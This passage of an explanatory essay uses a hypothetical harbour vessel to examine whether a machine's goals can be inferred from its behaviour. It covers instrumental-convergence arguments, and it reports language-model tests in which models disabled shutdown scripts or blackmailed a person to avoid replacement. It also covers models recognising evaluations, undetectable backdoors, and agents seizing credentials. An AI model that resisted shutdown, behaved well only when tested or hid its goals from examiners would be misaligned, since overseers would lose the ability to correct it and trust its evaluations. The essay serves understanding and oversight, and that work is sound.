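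The third bias is toward keeping present desires. Suppose a machine will have to choose between $a$ and $b$, and changing its desires now would make it choose $a$. The machine is comparing one future in which its desires have changed with two in which they haven't. If the values of all three come from the same distribution, one of the two unchanged futures is best two thirds of the time.

| Bostrom's instrumental goal | Do random desires generally favour it? | Gallow's reason |
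|---|---|---|
| Keeping the same goal | Yes, in many simple decisions | An unchanged machine can choose whichever outcome it now prefers |
| Survival | No | Risking death can lead to more choices than staying safe |
| Better reasoning | No | The machine can't easily predict what it would do afterwards |
| Better technology | No | The results may be unpredictable |
| More resources | No | They don't in general leave less to chance |

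The most surprising conclusion is that a bias toward having more choices isn't necessarily a bias toward staying alive. Gallow imagines a machine that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. A machine with random desires is much more likely to play, because every extra round adds new possible outcomes, and the machine may happen to want one of them.

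Even where a bias exists, it may be small. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't choose either. Gallow proves that if there are three options the machine could value differently, it has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one. A harbour master who knew only that the vessel was rational therefore couldn't rule out any of the three.

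### Replies to Gallow

Critics complain that Gallow's models leave out the actions in dispute. People expect a machine to gather fuel because it can use the fuel later, but a model with a single decision includes no later decision about using it. The result about even odds is still true when each option is a complete plan, but it then concerns the choice between plans rather than whether the machine will gather fuel.

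For example, suppose the vessel can reach two harbours on its present fuel and eight others if it refuels first. If its desires are random, each of the ten plans is equally likely to be the best. Eight of them begin with refuelling, so there is an 80% chance that the best plan does.

The bias toward keeping choices open that Gallow describes also favours refuelling here, so the disagreement is about how many real decisions resemble this one. If refuelling has unpredictable consequences, the bias against leaving things to chance favours not refuelling. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions a machine could face, so he can't say which bias usually wins. The critics are right that his even odds don't refute the usual argument, but their example works because someone chose a decision in which fuel opens up more destinations.

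A second complaint is about the third condition for random desires. A vessel that likes being at the pier at noon probably also likes being there a minute later, so its desires for similar worlds should be related. That relation can make resources more useful than Gallow allows. For example, if the vessel cares about how many boats are in the harbour, fuel will help it whether it wants more boats or fewer.

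Other critics object to the idea of a random goal, since real machines get their goals from particular makers and training processes. This objection seems right, but it's as much a problem for the argument that most goals favour survival as it is for Gallow's reply.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default*, concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but that it may not help much with prediction. Without substantial information about a machine's final goals, we can't always say which of its options gives it more power. For example, whether the harbour vessel would gain more power from extra fuel or a better sonar depends on whether it needs to travel or to map. Tarsney thinks the idea is more predictive for a machine with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power, which a small boat doesn't have.

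### More resources than what?

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions a different step. A machine has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of its goals, so the argument depends on what "promotes" means. The obvious definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this leaves open which alternative the action should be compared with.

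We can't define promoting a goal as making it more likely than it would be if the agent did nothing. Sharadin describes a job applicant who will get the job only by doing nothing further. Doing nothing clearly promotes that goal, but it can't make the goal more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin therefore always compares one action with another, and says that one action, *rather than* some alternative, promotes the goal.

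This makes Bostrom's argument less alarming. For almost any goal, Brett would do better to cook and eat people than to cook and eat poison, but that's no reason to fear him unless those are his only options. Similarly, acquiring enormous resources promotes almost any goal better than acquiring none, but it promotes only some goals better than acquiring moderate resources. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now will do just as well with a dollar as with a million.

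The harbour master can more safely predict that the vessel will want fuel than that it will seize the fuel depot, because almost any job at sea requires some fuel but few require a whole depot.

Bostrom anticipated part of this objection. A machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips might make them and then keep using resources to check that there are 32, since each check slightly raises its confidence. That reply works only if the machine has nothing it would rather do and loses nothing it cares about by checking. The reply wouldn't apply to someone who wants the gum right now. Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit that goal more closely, and argues that this account doesn't support the alarming conclusion either.

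So the argument best supports predictions about modest and obviously useful means to a goal. It weakens as the predicted behaviour gets more extreme, unless observers know that the machine's goal has no natural limit.

### Machines that last

A second general constraint applies regardless of a machine's goals. If some machines last longer or make more copies of themselves than others, the machines that remain will mostly be those that behave in ways that help them last or multiply, whatever their builders intended.

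Suppose that 1% of a large fleet of abandoned vessels happen to steer away from patrol boats, and that each year the patrols remove half of the ordinary vessels but only a tenth of the avoiders. Avoiders make up about 16% of the remaining vessels after five years and about 78% after ten. Their share rises without any vessel learning anything or needing to care about surviving. If the avoiders could also build copies that avoided patrol boats, their share would grow faster.

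This kind of selection works under three conditions:

- The machines differ in ways that affect how long they last or how often someone or something copies them.
- Each machine keeps those traits, and any copies inherit them.
- The process has gone on long enough, with enough losses, to make a difference.

A newly built machine that has never been in danger meets none of these conditions on its own. The harbour master might therefore check the hull for barnacles, as a sign of how long the vessel has been at sea. In the example above, a vessel is about 19 times more likely to survive five years of patrols if it is an avoider than if it isn't, so its survival provides nearly 13 decibans of evidence. Five years in a warehouse would provide no evidence, because the vessel would not have been in danger there.

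Selection favours whatever helps a machine survive in its actual surroundings, and that might be obedience. If owners refuel the vessels that do as they're told and scrap the rest, the survivors will be docile and may shut down whenever someone asks. Selection can also favour a design even when the machines built to it are destroyed. An explosive boat destroys itself when it attacks, but a navy will order more of the same type if the attack succeeds.

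Competition can also select for consistency. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy travelling in circles. Other agents can exploit preferences like these, so economic competition and evolution tend to remove them. But this pressure acts only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, so a machine that never trades with anyone could keep its circular preferences for years.

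### What AI agents have done

Since 2025, researchers have looked for self-preservation in language models, with mixed results. In one kind of test, they gave a model simple problems to solve and warned it that its computer would shut down before it finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script to keep working, in some cases despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. In another, a model working for a fictional company learned of the company's plan to replace it and of an embarrassing secret about the person responsible. Models from several developers tried to blackmail that person.

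Sceptics reply that a model told both to finish its problems and to allow the shutdown may have misjudged which instruction took priority. When researchers made clear that the shutdown did, some models stopped interfering, but others still sometimes interfered. The blackmail tests were also artificial, because the researchers left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced.

Omohundro's chess robot does not value its own existence, and a model that disables a shutdown script only to finish its work may not either. It is more useful to ask whether the model resists because it has worked out that shutdown would stop it from finishing, or because it has learned from human writing how machines in stories behave. Observers could test this by giving the model a task it can complete only by shutting down. A model reasoning about how to finish its task should then shut down, while one imitating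 a story might still resist.

If the models are imitating stories, we can infer little from their behaviour about a machine that never learned from human writing, but if they are reasoning about how to achieve a goal, another capable planner might behave the same way.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 provide evidence that didn't come from a test of self-preservation. Many of them were trying to obtain infrastructure or credentials, the sort of resource gathering that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But some gave up their own chance of passing to help the others, so the incident supports the prediction about resources better than the prediction about survival.

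### When the means are informative

If the vessel plans well and still has work to do, the harbour master can reasonably expect it to resist anyone who tries to reprogram it. But a vessel built to guard would have as much reason to resist as one built to attack, so this doesn't tell him whether to welcome it.

He can learn more if the vessel doesn't do what most goals would require. Suppose it burns so much fuel that it can no longer leave the harbour. A mapper might do this one time in twenty and a guard one time in ten. An attacker might do it half the time, because an explosive boat doesn't need to return. With these invented figures, the chance of an attack would rise from about 6% to about 26%.

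The particular resources a machine gathers can also be evidence of its goals. Every vessel needs power, whatever its goal, but few goals would require a vessel to return repeatedly to record the engine noise of a single tanker.

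## What if the machine or its maker is hiding the goal?

A vessel that keeps returning to record one tanker's engine reveals its purpose. Its makers could hide that purpose by programming it to behave like a survey boat until the day of the attack, or whenever it detects that people are examining it.

If a machine's goal is unknown but not hidden, more watching and better experiments will usually help in the end. But when the machine or its maker is hiding the goal, the machine's behaviour depends on whether anyone is testing it, so good behaviour in a test is evidence of a harmless goal only if a hostile machine would sometimes have failed.

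Some of the people who made Volkswagen's diesel cars intended to deceive, though the cars themselves had no such intention. In September 2015 US regulators accused the company of installing software that used the steering wheel's position, the speed and other readings to detect when a car was undergoing an emissions test. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They had been passing official tests since the 2009 model year.

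### The arithmetic of passed tests

Suppose the harbour master thinks there is a 10% chance that the vessel is hostile. He arranges 100 tests, such as towing decoy tankers past it, and it passes them all. Assume that a harmless vessel always passes and that a hostile one would fail each test independently with probability $f$. After $n$ passes,

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid n \text{ passes}) = \frac{0.1\,(1-f)^n}{0.1\,(1-f)^n + 0.9}$$

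If $f$ is 5%, a hostile vessel has a 0.6% chance of passing all 100 tests, so the probability that this one is hostile falls from 10% to about 0.07%. If a hostile vessel would recognise every test and behave well, $f$ is zero and the probability stays at 10%, however many tests he runs.

He probably doesn't know which of these cases he is in. The table shows what happens if he allows for both.

| Chance that a hostile vessel would recognise every test | Probability of hostility after 100 passes | Lowest it can go with more tests |
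|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.07% | Close to 0% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Beyond the first hundred tests, he would learn more by finding out whether the vessel can recognise a test than by running another thousand.

A machine can also pass a test without recognising that it is being tested. If the vessel attacks only ships with hot engine exhaust, it will ignore every towed decoy, and the harbour master will be as misled as if the vessel had known about the test.

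### How often AI models recognise a test

Researchers have measured test recognition mostly in language models. One method is to ask the model afterwards whether it was in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute did this with two successive Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who relied on those unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was worse at recognising tests.

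*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely mentioned being tested, and treats the rate of these mentions as a lower bound on how often the models noticed they were being tested.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built simple classifiers to distinguish test prompts from real conversations using the activations of six open-weight models. Given one random prompt of each kind, the classifier at each model's best layer identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that the model had noticed a test. The classifier's score for a prompt also poorly predicted whether the model would mention being tested.

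Donnelly and colleagues wanted to know when a model recognises a prompt as a test without saying so. They trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it judged that it was being tested, and not to discuss tests in its reasoning. The table shows how often the sign appeared. In the last column, a system prompt reminded the model that it belonged to a fictional family of models with this habit and told it it was being evaluated.

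| Prompts | Sign appeared, no added instructions | Sign appeared, model told it was a test |
|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge exam | 90.8% | 99.9% |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 89.4% | 99.8% |
| Harmful requests | 0.0% | 94.3% |
| Harmful tasks for an agent | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Real conversations | 7.7% | 62.1% |

The model's habit of adding the sign probably didn't carry over to agent tasks, so the sign's rarity there is weak evidence that models don't notice realistic agent tests. This model hardly ever used the sign in those tests even when told outright that they were tests, and the original model had written about being evaluated in 13.5% of the tempting scenarios. The figures for exam questions are more convincing.

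Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations, using ten classifiers, 22 versions of a method that translates activations into words, and activation oracles. None predicted it reliably. This is consistent with Heidari and colleagues' result, because their classifier had the easier task of identifying which kind of dataset a prompt came from, not whether the model had taken that prompt for a test.

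A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Donnelly and colleagues summarise several experiments on this, with mixed results. Schoen and colleagues changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing reasoning about being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem changed models' behaviour on safety questions by steering their activations, but the size and even direction of the effect varied between models. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Models that mention being tested also tend to behave more safely, though this is only a correlation.

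Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

If a hostile machine recognised a random 45.5% of the harbour master's tests and failed 5% of the rest, it would fail about 2.7% of all tests. A hundred passes would still reduce the probability of hostility from 10% to 0.7%. But recognition isn't random. If all hundred tests resemble exam questions, a machine that recognises one as a test will probably recognise nearly all of them.

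### Behaviour that no efficient examiner can find

Volkswagen's software could be found, but a maker can hide behaviour much better than that, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). The maker plants a backdoor that responds only to inputs prepared with a secret key. Anyone with the key can change any input very slightly and get whatever output they want. Without the key, no efficient examiner can tell that the backdoor exists. An examiner is efficient if their computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

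Imagine a harbour vessel that faithfully guards the fuel pier until its owner sets out a buoy with a particular pattern painted on it.

The theorem has one version for examiners who can only query the model and two for examiners who can see everything, including the weights and the training data.

| Examiner's access | Models covered | What has to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any | Forging a digital signature |
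| Full | Models trained with a method called random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices |
| Full | Simple networks with one hidden layer of random features | Finding a planted clique, or a related statistical problem |

An examiner who could only query the backdoored model and the original couldn't find even one input on which they differ. The backdoors that stay hidden even from an examiner with full access are more striking, but they cover only two simple kinds of model. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether other popular training methods allow such backdoors.

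Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to make a program that is hard to check, whereas Rice's theorem doesn't show that any particular program is. Unlike Rice, they had to rely on unproven assumptions, and AI systems have recently weakened some similar ones.

*Digital signatures.* On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected systems, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which include signature schemes and use different mathematics, were not affected. The theorem needs only one secure signature scheme, so it still stands, although a backdoor built on a weakened scheme might now be easier to find.

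A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in a very large number of dimensions, and some questions about such grids seem extremely hard to answer. The backdoor theorem relies on lattices without extra algebraic structure. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks lattices with this structure, which designers use because it makes encryption faster. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithm gains an advantage only when the structure is far larger than in any standard, so it isn't a practical attack. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the structure, which the group counts as evidence that they are secure.

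In the planted clique problem, each pair of people in a network of $n$ are friends with probability one half. Someone then secretly makes $k$ of them all friends with one another, and the task is to find those $k$ people. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), nobody has found an efficient method for groups much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, despite decades of effort.

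A saboteur who isn't the maker has fewer options. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of some training examples. Kaneko proved that a backdoor planted this way can't have this kind of cryptographic protection, because training the model on those examples is a way of learning the secret rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could recover the rule by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models, the defence succeeded in the same cases as the attack.

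This doesn't affect Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem, in which the maker interferes with other parts of the process, such as the random numbers used in training. It wouldn't help the harbour master much either, because he would need examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and with an explosive boat he might get only one.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Perhaps observers don't need to find the backdoor in advance. It could be enough to notice when someone is about to use it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

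1. The attacker chooses a normal function $f$ from some class, and the kind of input it will usually receive.
2. Chance picks one such input as the trigger.
3. The attacker replaces $f$ with a function from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with $f$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

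A defender with unlimited computing time can win with a probability of about

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - c\,d\,\varepsilon\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant and $d$ is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defence works by imitation. The defender trains a new function on a sample of the suspect's ordinary answers, checks what it would do with the current input, repeats this with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote. If most of the imitations disagree with the suspect, the input is probably the trigger.

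Similarly, engineers with a copy of the harbour vessel's software could train several controllers to imitate its responses to everyday traffic. When a warship appeared, they would compare what the controllers and the vessel's software would do. This defence works best against the rare triggers that ordinary tests are least likely to find, because those triggers seldom get into the samples the controllers learn from.

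In general, the voting method takes far too long, but Christiano and colleagues showed that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions. For decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, the defender only has to check whether an input ends up unusually deep in the chart, assuming all inputs are equally likely. But no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small circuits if two cryptographic assumptions hold: some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and a maker can scramble programs so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled copy came from.

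The main obstacle to using any of this against an opponent is that the trigger in step 2 is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues say an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily hide a backdoor, and the harbour vessel's makers could choose any trigger they liked.

They were more interested in an AI system that has learned by itself to behave well only in training. Nobody picks a random trigger in that case either, but the developers have the full training records, which the harbour master lacks, and those records might be enough to detect the behaviour.

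### What concealment costs

A hostile machine usually has to perform worse to hide its goal. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Meta-Cognition*, show that a radar can mask its utility function from Afriat's test by deliberately choosing worse settings, which reduces its performance. Their companion paper, *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is about hiding limits rather than preferences, and shows that better masking requires departing further from the best response.

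An attacker disguised as a guard has to spend time and fuel guarding. If it can't tell decoys from real tankers, it must also spare them all or risk exposing itself. The harbour master can take advantage of this by having tugs escort real tankers exactly as they escort decoys, which would protect the tankers even if he never learned what the vessel was for. This works less well if the vessel needs to attack only once, because it can wait for something nobody could have staged, such as the arrival of a particular warship.

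Observers can also make tests more like real use. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on ordinary roads, without needing to know how the software recognised a laboratory. Even a few convincing tests help. If only 20 of the harbour master's 100 tests are indistinguishable from real events, and a hostile vessel would fail each of those 5% of the time, the probability of hostility falls from 10% to 3.8%. But he can't be sure which 20 they were, or that there were any.

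Observers who control the machine can try to disable hidden behaviour without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to the inputs can neutralise a backdoor that depends on tiny changes to them, if observers know roughly how large those changes are. A maker who expects the noise can prepare larger changes. Observers can also try a little extra training, but the backdoors based on signatures can survive it.

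### When an opponent chooses to disclose

An opponent may want to be believed. If the harbour vessel is a harmless survey boat, its owners don't want the navy to sink it. But saying that it is harmless achieves little, because the owners of an attack vessel would say the same.

A statement is more credible if making it would harm a liar more than an honest speaker. The political scientist James Fearon described two ways governments can make their statements credible. They can give up something they won't get back, or they can arrange to be harmed if they break their word. Offering to let the harbour master inspect the vessel is credible for a similar reason, because an inspection would ruin an attacker's plan.

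The chance of an attack was about 6% after four days of watching. Suppose the owners of a harmless vessel would accept an inspection 60% of the time and the owners of an attacker 5% of the time (both figures are invented). If the owners accept, the chance of an attack falls to about 0.5%, even before the inspection takes place. If they refuse, it rises only to about 13%, because honest owners often have secrets too. One good reason for secrecy, given by Pattanayak and colleagues, is that an adversary who works out what a radar is trying to achieve can use that knowledge to jam it.

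Inspectors can check what a vessel carries much more easily than they can check its software. If they find no explosives, the vessel can't blow up a tanker, whatever software it runs. But its owners could replace the software by radio as soon as the inspectors left. Inspectors could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved version and check it again later, which would show whether the software had changed, but not whether the approved version had a backdoor.

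Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a maker could prove it had followed an agreed training procedure, using random numbers supplied by the inspectors. This would block the two backdoors they describe that stay hidden even from inspectors with full access. But the proof takes much more computing than the training alone. It also requires both sides to agree on the procedure beforehand, and an opponent is unlikely to let a rival choose how it trains its weapons.

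Governments have therefore mostly discussed confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. An early precedent is a 1907 Hague convention, which banned torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target and required states to announce, as soon as military needs allowed, where they had laid mines. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on signals for warships manoeuvring near each other and on regular meetings to review incidents.

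In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military systems. They also proposed marking such systems and designating areas that the systems would not enter. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration that more than fifty states have endorsed. It says that militaries should be able to deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Support for further commitments has been uneven. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles on military AI, but the United States and China did not.

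Most of these measures would let states keep their machines' goals secret. A state can promise that its vessels will stay 500 metres from other countries' ships without saying what the vessels are for, and observers can check the promise by watching where the vessels go. The harbour master might find such a promise more useful than an honest account of the vessel's mission.

### If the maker doesn't know either

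A sincere account could also be wrong. The makers of a machine that learned its behaviour may know only what they rewarded, as with the vessel that learned to guard lit piers instead of fuel piers. They have the training records and the weights, but in auditing games, examiners with full access often miss a planted goal. Donnelly and colleagues couldn't reliably tell from their own model's activations when it thought it was being tested. An opponent's engineers might likewise sincerely report a hundred passed tests without knowing that the machine had recognised them as tests.

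If an owner is completely honest but wrong about the goals of one machine in twenty, the owner's word alone leaves a 5% chance that this machine is pursuing something else. Stronger proof of honesty won't change that figure, but learning how the owner trained and tested the machine might, for example if the tests looked nothing like real use.

Opponents may have more reason to be frank about malfunctions than about missions, since neither side wants a malfunction to start a war. Ukraine and Romania are on good terms, but rivals could also agree to send warnings like the one about the drone at Constanta. Ukraine's navy only had to say that it had lost control of the drone, not predict where it would go.
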